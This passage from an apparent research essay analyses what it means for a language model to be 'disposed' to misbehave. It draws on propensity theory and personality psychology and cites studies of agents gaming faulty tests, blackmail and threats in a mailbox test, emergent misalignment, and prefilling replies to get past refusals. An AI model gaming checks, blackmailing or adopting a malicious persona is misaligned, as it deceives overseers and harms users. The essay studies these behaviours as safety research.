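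*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a safety benchmark. The pooled failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three runs. Those pairs may still fail occasionally, since a prompt with a 1% failure rate passes all three runs 97% of the time. Broadwater found that most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

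### Frequency against severity

Averaging severity scores can also hide differences between agents, even on a single prompt. Suppose we score two more mail agents' behavior for severity from 0 to 100. The flatterer adds insincere praise to 20% of its emails, which scores 1 each time. The deleter wipes the whole mailbox in 0.2% of runs, which scores 100 each time. Both have an average severity of 0.2, but in 10,000 runs the flatterer should produce about 2,000 emails with insincere praise, while the deleter should wipe about 20 mailboxes.

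The two agents tie only because the evaluator treated one lost mailbox as equal in harm to 100 insincere compliments. Had the evaluator given a lost mailbox a severity of 1,000, the deleter would have come out ten times worse. A defender of averages could reply that if the original severities are right, a company that wants to minimise total harm has no reason to prefer either agent. But even with the right severities, the average measures only how much harm the agents do. It doesn't show that one is disposed to flatter and the other, very weakly, to delete mail.

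Li and colleagues' results contain a real tie of this sort. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6-27B had average severities of 1.68 and 1.67, but Llama reached the threshold for misconduct in 16.2% of runs and Qwen in 43.8%. Graver violations by Llama can't alone explain the tie, because even if every one had scored the maximum of 5, they would have contributed only 0.81 to its average. More than half of Llama's total must come from runs that scored below 3, a range that covers negligence and violations the agent corrected itself. Li and colleagues report the misconduct rate next to the average severity, which lets readers see this difference.

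### Real traffic as the prompt distribution

The obvious reply to the problem of choosing $D$ is to use the distribution of prompts that the model actually receives. The expected rate would then be a fact about the world, and B's rate would be 1% or 10% depending on what its users send. Before turning to underlying traits, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that such scores depend on a benchmark's mixture of situations. Using the actual distribution also answers that objection.

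One difficulty is that hardly anyone knows this distribution. There is no traffic to sample before release, and after release outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. When Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even the private sample left out business customers and conversations with attachments. Rare failures are even harder to estimate, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

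The distribution of prompts also shifts as new applications, world events and the school year change what people ask. For the typical category in OpenAI's data, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Attackers shift the distribution on purpose. Someone who finds B's bad prompt can make B misbehave every time, but would need about 100 attempts on average to make A misbehave once.

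The more basic objection is that a disposition shouldn't change just because the users do. A glass is more likely to break in a clumsy household, but it isn't more fragile there. Similarly, when the bad prompt rises from 1% to 10% of B's traffic, B would still respond to each prompt exactly as before, so it would be odd to say that B has become ten times more disposed to misbehave.

A defender could say that the expected rate is an extrinsic disposition, like vulnerability, and belongs to the model together with its users. A company could use this rate to estimate the harm its product will do next month. But a difference between two rates could come entirely from the users, so the rate is unsuitable for comparing two models or finding out what training changed.

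The defender could instead include $D$ in the claim, just as one can include the temperature in the stimulus. B then has a rate of 1% relative to the old traffic and 10% relative to the new, and both statements remain true whatever the users do. But B now has a separate rate for every possible distribution, and we have no reason to call any one of them its disposition. B's rate is 100% on one prompt and 0% on the other 99. We can calculate the average for any traffic from this list, but no single average is enough to recover the list.

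## The whole conditional distribution as the disposition

A model's rate of misbehaviour on each prompt comes from the probabilities that it assigns to particular texts. On the distribution view, all of these probabilities together make up the disposition. The model pairs every context $x$ with a distribution over continuations:

$$x \mapsto P(\cdot \mid x)$$

The dot stands for every possible continuation of $x$. Strictly speaking, this function is a mathematical object, and the disposition is the property of responding to texts as the function describes. The temperature and the sampler are part of the stimulus, so we assume a temperature of 1 and a sampler that excludes no tokens.

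On this view, the mailbox model's 12 threats and 88 harmless replies all display one disposition. Models A and B both misbehave 1% of the time, but they have different dispositions because their misbehaviour is distributed differently across the prompts. Two models with the same most probable answer also have different dispositions if one gives it 51% of the time and the other 98%.

Still, it sounds odd to call a set of probabilities a disposition. A glass displays its fragility by breaking, which seems different from having a probability of breaking.

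### Chance distributions as displays

The philosopher D. H. Mellor had an answer to this long before language models existed. Mellor (1971), in *The Matter of Chance*, treats a coin's bias as a disposition of the coin, and the chances of heads and tails as what manifests it. He calls such dispositions propensities. (AI evaluators use the same word more loosely, for whatever a model tends to do.) Glynn (2011), in his *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

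1. If a thing has a physical disposition, it displays it every time the right kind of trial occurs.
2. The same coin sometimes lands heads and sometimes lands tails.
3. So neither heads nor tails can be the display of its bias.
4. The chance distribution is the same on every flip, so it can be the display.

The mailbox model fits this pattern well. The conditional "If the model received $x$, it would give threats a probability of 0.12" is true in all 100 runs, including the 88 that don't end in a threat. The simple conditional analysis implied that the model gained and lost its disposition from run to run. Treating the distribution as the manifestation removes this problem.

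Step 1 is doubtful, however, because it implies that a glass that survives a hard knock wasn't fragile at the time, which Hájek denies about his lucky glass. Glynn finds no good argument for the step in Mellor's book and prefers a simpler picture, in which every disposition gives rise to a chance distribution and some of these distributions are trivial. A glass that is certain to break has a chance of 1, Hájek's glass has 0.9 and the mailbox model has 0.12. The distribution view therefore doesn't require that ordinary dispositions always show themselves.

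Vetter objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that a disposition to have a high chance of breaking is not a disposition to break. This is less of a problem for language models than for glasses, because a network's next-token probabilities are numbers that anyone with access to the machine can print, whereas the number one half doesn't appear anywhere in a coin flip. The 0.12 can be calculated from those probabilities, though no computer ever holds it in memory.

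The weights therefore reliably produce the distribution, while the whole system, including the sampler, produces a threat only some of the time. *The Chances of Propensities* (Suárez, 2017) allows us to say either that a propensity fixes the chances with certainty or that it fixes the outcome up to a certain probability. It also separates propensities from chances, and chances from frequencies. In the mailbox test, the propensity belongs to the weights, the chance of a threat is 0.12 and the frequency is 12 in 100. The frequency could easily have been 9 or 16 in 100 with the same propensity and chance. Suárez mentions but sets aside the possibility that a propensity fixes even the chances only probabilistically. Real servers come close to this, since Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities shift slightly when other users' prompts run alongside.

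### Popper's alternative

Karl Popper, whose propensity theory is better known than Mellor's, ascribed propensities to the whole arrangement for producing an outcome, such as a die together with the way someone throws it. Charles Sanders Peirce had ascribed them to the die. We face the same choice with a language model, whose dispositions we can ascribe to the deployed system or to the weights. The choice matters less if we include the temperature in the stimulus.

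The theories also differ in what a propensity produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that, for the early Popper, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. For Ronald Giere, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three on each throw. Popper moved towards the single-case view in a 1990 book, and *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* finds both views in his papers from the 1950s.

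On Popper's early theory, the mailbox system has a strong disposition to threaten people in about 12% of runs over a long series. In 10,000 runs, the probability of between 1,100 and 1,300 threats is about 99.8%, but in 100 runs, the probability of 11, 12 or 13 threats is only about 35%. On Giere's theory, the system has a weak disposition to threaten on each run. Mellor's theory fits language models better than Popper's early theory, because a company may run a prompt only once, and the network still produces a full distribution on that run.

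The notation $P(y \mid x)$ can mislead because ordinary conditional probabilities can be reversed. Given the probability of $y$ given $x$, and how common $x$ and $y$ are, anyone can work out the probability of $x$ given $y$. Paul Humphreys objected that propensities don't reverse like this. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. Likewise, the mailbox model has a propensity to write a threat after reading about its replacement, but a given threat has no propensity to have come from that prompt. How often threats come from that prompt depends on what people send. Suárez avoids the problem by treating the propensity as an index that picks out a distribution. The function above likewise gives one distribution over outputs for each context and no distribution over contexts.

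### Dispositions with many tracks

Philosophers described dispositions with many stimuli and many manifestations long before anyone applied the idea to computers. Gilbert Ryle's example in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) was Elizabeth Bennet's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen couldn't convey it by naming one thing Elizabeth does in one kind of situation, so she showed how Elizabeth acts, speaks and thinks in many different situations.

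A language model has an extremely multi-track disposition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, each with its own distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. J. Lowe denies that any disposition can be multi-track, so on his view the model would have a separate disposition for each prompt. The distributions would be the same either way, but there is a practical reason to call them one disposition: they don't vary independently. They all come from the same parameters, so training on some prompts changes the responses to others. Kutasov and colleagues relied on this when they reduced blackmail by training on different situations.

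Psychologists have reached a similar view of human character. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) describe a trait such as extraversion as a density distribution of states, where a state is how extraverted someone is acting at a given time. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. The typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits, and behaviour varied more within people than between them. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites other findings that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in such states.

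*The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* cites research showing that a person's spread is also fairly stable, so two people with the same average can reliably differ in how much they vary. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* therefore calls the average an incomplete indicator of personality.

But a density distribution leaves out the situations. Applied to a language model, it would be

$$P_D(y) = \sum_x D(x)\, P(y \mid x)$$

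which mixes the model's responses together according to how common each prompt is. Models A and B would again look the same, with 1% bad outputs and 99% good ones.

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda's theory keeps the situations separate by describing personality as a set of if-then patterns. *Micro-Discipline* gives the example of someone who stays calm under routine pressure but reacts strongly to social rejection. Behaviour varies a good deal between situations, but the pattern across them forms what *Contextual Variability in Personality* calls a stable "personality signature". The function $x \mapsto P(\cdot \mid x)$ combines the two theories by giving a whole distribution of responses for each situation. It is also easier to study in a language model than in a person, because a person can't go through the same situation repeatedly without remembering the earlier times.

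Some philosophers treat belief similarly. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that believing plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and so on. The pattern also includes wearing them to repel an unwanted suitor, so a response that seems contrary in an unusual situation can belong to the same disposition.

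Schwitzgebel thinks full belief may require consciousness, so he proposes the term "belief*" for the behavioural part of the pattern, which a language model could have. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 99% of its direct answers but treats Sydney as the capital in 30% of the travel plans it writes, he would probably call this an in-between case. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are confident that language models have internal representations of the world but less sure that they have stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing a goal. The distribution contains the behavioural evidence needed to answer this, but someone still has to decide how much stability is enough.

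### Cheating alone and in company

Experiments on cheating by AI agents show that a model's behaviour in one context can reveal little about its behaviour in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

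There were 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents in total. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose results include the following:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
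| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the difference between 7% and 94% is very large. Testing the model only on its own would have shown a mild tendency to cheat. Rankings of models can change too. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated less than GPT-5.6 Terra (9% against 17%), but with one accepted cheat it cheated more (86% against 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

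Vaid points out that the weights were fixed throughout, and contrasts the results with earlier research that treated this kind of cheating as a property of a single model. On the distribution view, it still is. Even if no agent had ever cheated, GPT-5.6 Luna would have cheated about 94% of the time if shown an accepted cheat. The context spreads through a team because each cheat enters the record that other agents read.

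This also explains a result that might look like habit formation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. The weights did not change in either case, but when the same agent continued, the accepted cheat was still part of the conversation.

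All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. Even "a teammate's accepted cheat" isn't a very precise description of the stimulus. In one comparison, agents copied the cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

### Objections to the distribution view

If the disposition is the whole function, then almost any change to the weights gives the model a new disposition. (An exception is swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections, which leaves every output the same.) But if a little extra training on recipes lowered the mailbox model's probability of a threat from 0.12 to 0.1199, it would be odd to say that the model had lost its old disposition.

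The natural reply is that dispositions can be more or less similar. A standard measure of the difference between two models $P$ and $Q$ in a context $x$ is the total variation distance:

$$d_x(P, Q) = \max_A \left| P(A \mid x) - Q(A \mid x) \right|$$

The total variation distance between two models in a given context is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. If the distance is 0.001, the probability of any kind of behaviour, however one describes it, differs between the models by at most a tenth of a percentage point in that context. Small differences in each token can add up, though. If the distance for the next token is never more than 0.0001, the distance for a 200-token email could still be almost 0.02.

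This works for a single context, but two models could be identical on a million prompts and completely different on the next. Model B differs from a perfectly behaved model on only one prompt in 100. We have to specify a range of contexts before we can call two models' dispositions nearly the same, so this view shares part of the averaging view's problem.

Another complaint is that someone who asks whether a model is disposed to threaten people wants a yes or a no, but the answer under the distribution view is a very long table of probabilities. They can get a yes or a no from the table once they choose a prompt and a threshold, but the view specifies neither. Some yes-or-no claims need no threshold, however. For example, an accepted cheat in the record makes GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to cheat, and a warning makes it less likely. Claims about what raises or lowers a probability may often be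 more useful than claims about whether the model "has" the disposition.

The distribution view also seems to redescribe the model without explaining anything. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and critics say propensity theories are just as empty. According to Glynn, Mellor replies that a disposition can explain its display if there are grounds for ascribing it other than the display itself. For example, a glass's fragility can explain why it broke because a law connects fragility with molecular structure.

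Mellor's treatment of coins shows how such grounds can establish a chance without any tosses. Suppose a coin has a T chalked on its heads side and an H on its tails side. If the chalk doesn't affect the bias, and the two sides match in every property that does, such as how the weight is distributed, then the side marked H must have the same chance of landing up as the heads side. But the side marked H is the tails side, so heads and tails must have equal chances of one half each.

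Anyone with a language model's weights can also calculate its next-token probabilities without sampling any text. But Glynn objects that if physical properties, such as a coin's centre of gravity, fix its chances under the laws of nature, adding a propensity between the properties and the chances explains nothing more. The same is true of language models if "disposition" is supposed to name something beyond the weights and what they produce.

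The distribution does explain some things. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) says that ten tosses of a fair coin give some tails because the chance of that is high (99.9%), and that this high chance results from the coin's fairness. Similarly, a 0.12 chance of a threat explains why the engineer saw at least one in 100 runs, since the probability of seeing none was about 3 in a million. The distribution doesn't explain why the chance is 0.12, or why an accepted cheat has so much influence.

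Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission to cheat, and also that the record shows agents a method that works. The labels clearly matter, because identical cheats had different effects under different labels, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which favours the second explanation. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is allowed), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label acts as permission.

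A model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello provides a clearer example of a successful explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how probes recovered the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7%, although its training data never described a board. If the model uses this information, that helps explain why it gives legal moves high probabilities, and the probabilities alone do not provide that explanation.

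The distribution view can accept all of this by leaving explanation to the causal basis. Fleeson and Jayawickreme similarly divide human traits into a descriptive part, the density distribution, and an explanatory part, social-cognitive mechanisms. Schwitzgebel adds that personality psychology can describe people's dispositions without describing their brains and still be scientific. This division wouldn't satisfy Mellor. In an essay collected in *Matters of Metaphysics*, he identifies dispositions with the properties that explain the events displaying them, so the disposition would be whatever property of the weights gives rise to the distribution.

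Finally, no one can observe the whole function. Donald Gillies dismissed single-case propensities as "metaphysical rather than scientific" because no test could check them. Language models are easier to check than most things with propensities, because anyone who has the weights can compute the next-token probabilities for any context. But there are about $10^{940}$ possible emails of 200 tokens, so even for one prompt, researchers have to estimate the probability of a threat by sampling. Customers who see only the text can't see even the token probabilities. And 84 honest runs by Claude Opus 5.5 don't prove that it never cheats in that situation, since a model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of being honest in all 84.

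This limits what people can know about a disposition, but it doesn't show that the disposition is unreal. A glass can be fragile even though nobody has dropped it in every possible way. Claims about particular parts of the function are easy to test. If someone claims that the mailbox model threatens people in fewer than 1% of runs on $x$, 12 threats in 100 runs are very strong evidence against the claim.

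### Everyday dispositions as coarse features

A compromise is to treat the function as the model's total disposition, and words like "deceptive" and "sycophantic" as names for coarse features of it. Calling a model disposed to do $A$ in circumstances $C$ then means that some summary of its rates of $A$ across the contexts in $C$ passes a threshold. The summary could be the mode, the average or the highest rate, so the earlier views become different ways of summarizing the same function.

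The best summary depends on the question. When GPT-5.6 Luna works alone, its most probable behaviour is honest, so that is the best guess about a single submission. A company estimating how many dishonest programs it will get needs the average rate. If it expects a tenth of its agents to see an accepted cheat and the rest to work alone, that average is $0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 94\%$, or about 16%. For someone worried about sabotage, the rate in the worst contexts is the most useful, because an attacker could plant cheats. In Vaid's experiment, the rate was 100% with three accepted cheats in the record.

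Under this compromise, what counts as a model's disposition to deceive depends on the behaviours, contexts, summary and threshold the speaker has in mind. One could object that this avoids the original question. But only the meaning of the everyday words varies with the speaker, as it does with "fragile", while the probabilities stay the same. Once the speaker has made these choices, the claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Sometimes the choices hardly matter. Almost any reasonable summary and threshold would count Claude Opus 4, with its 96% blackmail rate in Anthropic's test, as disposed to blackmail in that test.

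As it stands, the compromise is too permissive. It would count a tendency to threaten people whenever the prompt has a prime number of tokens as a disposition. That tendency would be a feature of the function, but a term for it would not be useful. A useful disposition term picks out contexts in which the model behaves similarly enough that its behaviour in some of them is evidence about the rest. Schwitzgebel requires something like this when he says that a believer must have the right pattern of dispositions robustly, across a wide variety of situations.

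Whether a group of contexts belongs together in this way has to be tested. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. On one programming problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. "Disposed to cheat when a neighbour cheats" therefore describes GPT-5.6 Luna well on the first problem and badly on the second, even though the two situations look alike and the weights are the same.

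## When one model can produce several characters

Words like "deceptive" and "irascible" normally describe people, and we expect a person's behaviour in one situation to be some guide to their behaviour in the next. A language model can write as a patient librarian in one conversation and as a gangster in another, with the same weights. Perhaps each character (or persona) behaves consistently, and the model's overall rates just combine the behaviour of its characters. In that case, the 12 threats in the mailbox test may have come from a different character than the 88 harmless replies.

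### From twenty questions to the Assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. Its network has learned to continue human text, so if the text opens by introducing a helpful assistant, the network will probably continue with what such an assistant would say. Unlike an actor who studies a role in advance, a chatbot never commits to a single well-defined character. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

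Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player in twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot answering the questions gives replies that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. Suppose a fork, a kettle and a tin opener all fit the answers so far. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name the fork. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot might name the kettle, which would make no sense if it had been thinking of a fork all along. In the same way, they argue, the chatbot keeps a set of possible characters open.

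Later models play such games in much the same way. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 writes that it is thinking of a secret five-letter word, then, when questioned, writes that no word exists. A model's description of how it works is weak evidence, but *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small test. In all five games, ChatGPT replied that it had picked a secret number. When the experimenter asked for the number, it made one up in four games and replied in the other that it had forgotten.

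A chatbot can commit itself in other ways, though. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, it could write the object down in notes that the user doesn't see. Networks also sometimes select a word well before producing it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered the words leading up to "rabbit".

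Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about networks that had only been pre-trained. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to today's assistants. On this theory, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then favours one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. A person who talks to Claude mostly interacts with this character, so its traits are the best guide to what the system will do.

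Marks and colleagues also show how other characters can influence the Assistant. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, as it is for the rogue AI in a well-known thought experiment. Claude's training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from stories about AI.

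### A mixture of characters

The theory suggests writing the model's conditional distribution as a mixture:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid k, x)$$

Here $k$ stands for a character, $P(k \mid x)$ is the weight the prompt gives that character, and $P(y \mid k, x)$ is the probability that the character continues the prompt with $y$. If the mailbox prompt gives 0.88 to a loyal clerk who never threatens anyone and 0.12 to a schemer who always does, the probability of a threat is $0.88 \times 0 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.12$.

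The model doesn't have to choose a character before it starts writing. Once it has written some text $y_1$, the weights change according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid x, y_1) = \frac{P(k \mid x)\, P(y_1 \mid k, x)}{P(y_1 \mid x)}$$

The weight on characters who would probably have written $y_1$ rises, and the weight on the others falls. Sampling token by token with these changing weights gives every text the same probability as picking one character at the start and letting it write the whole text. A finished conversation can therefore look like the work of a single character even though nothing selected that character in advance.

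The formula alone explains very little, because one can write any distribution as a mixture in countless ways, even with a separate character for every possible text. The theory is informative only if there are fairly few characters and each behaves recognisably across many prompts.

There is some evidence for this from inside the networks. According to Beckmann and Butlin, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles each and recorded their average internal activity in each role. In Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. Reaching 70% took 8 directions in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. This suggests that roles differ in a limited number of ways, but they could still blend into one another rather than form separate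 characters.

### Three bad answers in a row

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of medical questions. It might always play the same careless doctor, who gives bad advice 20% of the time. Or it might play a good doctor in 80% of conversations and a malicious one, who always gives bad advice, in the other 20%. There are also cases in between. For example, in 7/8 of conversations the model might play a doctor who gives bad advice 10% of the time, and in the other 1/8, one who gives it 90% of the time.

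| In one conversation | One careless doctor | Good or malicious doctor | 10% or 90% doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is bad | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second is bad, given that the first was | 20% | 100% | 55% |
| At least one of three is bad | 48.8% | 20% | 36.2% |
| All three are bad | 0.8% | 20% | 9.2% |

An evaluator who asks one question per conversation can't tell these models apart, however many questions they ask. Asking three questions in three separate conversations doesn't help either, because the model starts afresh each time, so the chance of three bad answers is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, in every column. But if the evaluator holds 100 conversations of three questions each with each model, the second model should give three bad answers in about 20 of them and the first in about one.

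This assumes the questions are equally likely to produce bad advice. If the careless doctor is hopeless on drug doses and excellent on everything else, three questions about doses would also produce three bad answers in a row, so the evaluator needs to mix topics.

The difference matters to an operator who can monitor conversations. Over ten questions, each of the first two models gives two bad answers on average. If the operator ends every conversation after the first bad answer, the average falls only to 0.89 for the careless doctor, because most of its conversations contain at least one bad answer. It falls to 0.2 for the model that plays either a good or a malicious doctor.

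Any average over opening questions is the same for both models, but their full conditional distributions differ because a context $x$ can include earlier answers. After one bad answer, the first model has a 20% chance of giving another, while the second is certain to. We can describe this difference without mentioning characters, but the characters explain why behaviour in so many different contexts should change together.

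### Staying consistent with earlier text

A run of bad answers isn't proof of a malicious character, because a model also tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in its own earlier text. Marks and colleagues note that people exploit this by starting the model's reply with a phrase like "Sure, I'm happy to help", which often gets it to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

The same thing happens with plain mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted errors into the record of a long task, and the more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But in *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse on a number puzzle after correctly judging an earlier draft to be wrong, while Nemotron models partly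 recovered. Models that start out reliable can be affected too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without errors in the context was a poor guide to its accuracy with them.

Someone who believes in characters could reply that the mixture predicts this. Wrong answers are evidence that the speaker tends to get things wrong, so incompetent characters gain weight. The reply is fair, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate. The next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far (apart from rounding), so one answer can affect the next only through that text. A bad answer therefore has the same effect whether the model wrote it or an experimenter pasted it in. A person's bad answer can reveal malice that was there before they spoke and would have shown itself later even if they had forgotten the answer, but a model with no hidden notes has nowhere to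 store a fact like that between answers.

A model that simply copies a bad answer should produce more answers like it, perhaps more bad medical advice, while a model playing a malicious character should also give bad financial advice and praise tyrants. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how bad behavior spreads by keeping harmful answers the same and changing how they appear in the prompt. The harmful text alone didn't make the model misbehave on unrelated questions. The result depended heavily on whether the prompt encouraged the model to continue the behavior, and also on whether the text appeared as the assistant's own message or came from another source. Exposure to bad text alone can't explain this, but a model could be continuing a broad pattern without simulating a particular character.

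*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a useful test in which a model answers the same question twice, once at the end of a five-turn conversation and once as a standalone question with the same evidence. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from the conversation. If the researchers also replaced the model's earlier replies with harmless ones, they could see how much of the difference those replies caused.

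Beckmann and Butlin changed the character without changing any words in the conversation. They used a long conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. As a model reads a conversation, it stores some of its internal activity for each token and uses it when writing later ones. The researchers shifted the activity stored for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards the Assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious being).

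So something more like a trait had carried over from the model's earlier replies, not just their wording, which was identical in both conditions. This was a preliminary experiment with one conversation and one model, and it involved claims of consciousness, so bad advice might not carry over in the same way.

A character can also fade or change during a conversation, which makes the three-question test less clear-cut. *The Assistant Axis* found that models drifted furthest from the Assistant in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed close to it in those about coding or writing. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more willing to answer unsafe questions than models without one, but moved back towards the ordinary refusal rate as the dialogue went on.

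### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for characters comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent or deceptive advice. Beckmann and Butlin report that it gave misaligned answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code.

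Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a person who slips security holes into someone's program without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to play malicious characters in all contexts. The theory also explains why the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then merely obedient. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3-mini rewarded for bad answers sometimes named such a character, a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

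The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). Training on insecure code reduced GPT-4.1's average from 93.3 to 41.9 and GPT-4o's from 93.2 to 67.7. Training on secure code left both averages almost unchanged or slightly higher. An average of 42 could come from every answer scoring about 42, or from 45% scoring 93 and the rest scoring 0. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* correctly argues that if roles compete with each other, we should expect a model to give misaligned answers only some of the time, but a single careless character would also do this.

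Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to testing consistency in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained a version of Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six kinds of bad data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. Depending on the version, 65% to 97% of the questions got a harmful answer in at least one of the ten runs. The share in a single run was lower for every version, so the models were not harmful every time. However, because the runs were independent, this result doesn't show whether a model played one character or two. A model with a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to each question would give at least one in ten runs to 89% of questions, whether it played one careless character or a mixture.

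Their other results complicate the idea of a single malicious character. The researchers showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. When asked which of two answers was its own, the insecure-code version chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless, and 14% if it was one of its most harmful.

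Perhaps the insecure-code version plays a hypocrite, or perhaps it plays one character when it gives advice and another when it talks about itself. The mixture formula allows both readings, because the weights $P(k \mid x)$ depend on the prompt. Other results also show that the prompt matters a lot. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models whose bad behaviour had apparently been removed, for example by further training on good data. They seemed fine on ordinary tests but misbehaved again when the prompt contained cues from the original bad training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), bad behaviour spread more easily to the same task in another subject than to a different task in a similar subject. A model trained to be a bad tutor behaved especially badly when tutoring, whereas a thoroughly malicious character ought to behave badly in every task.

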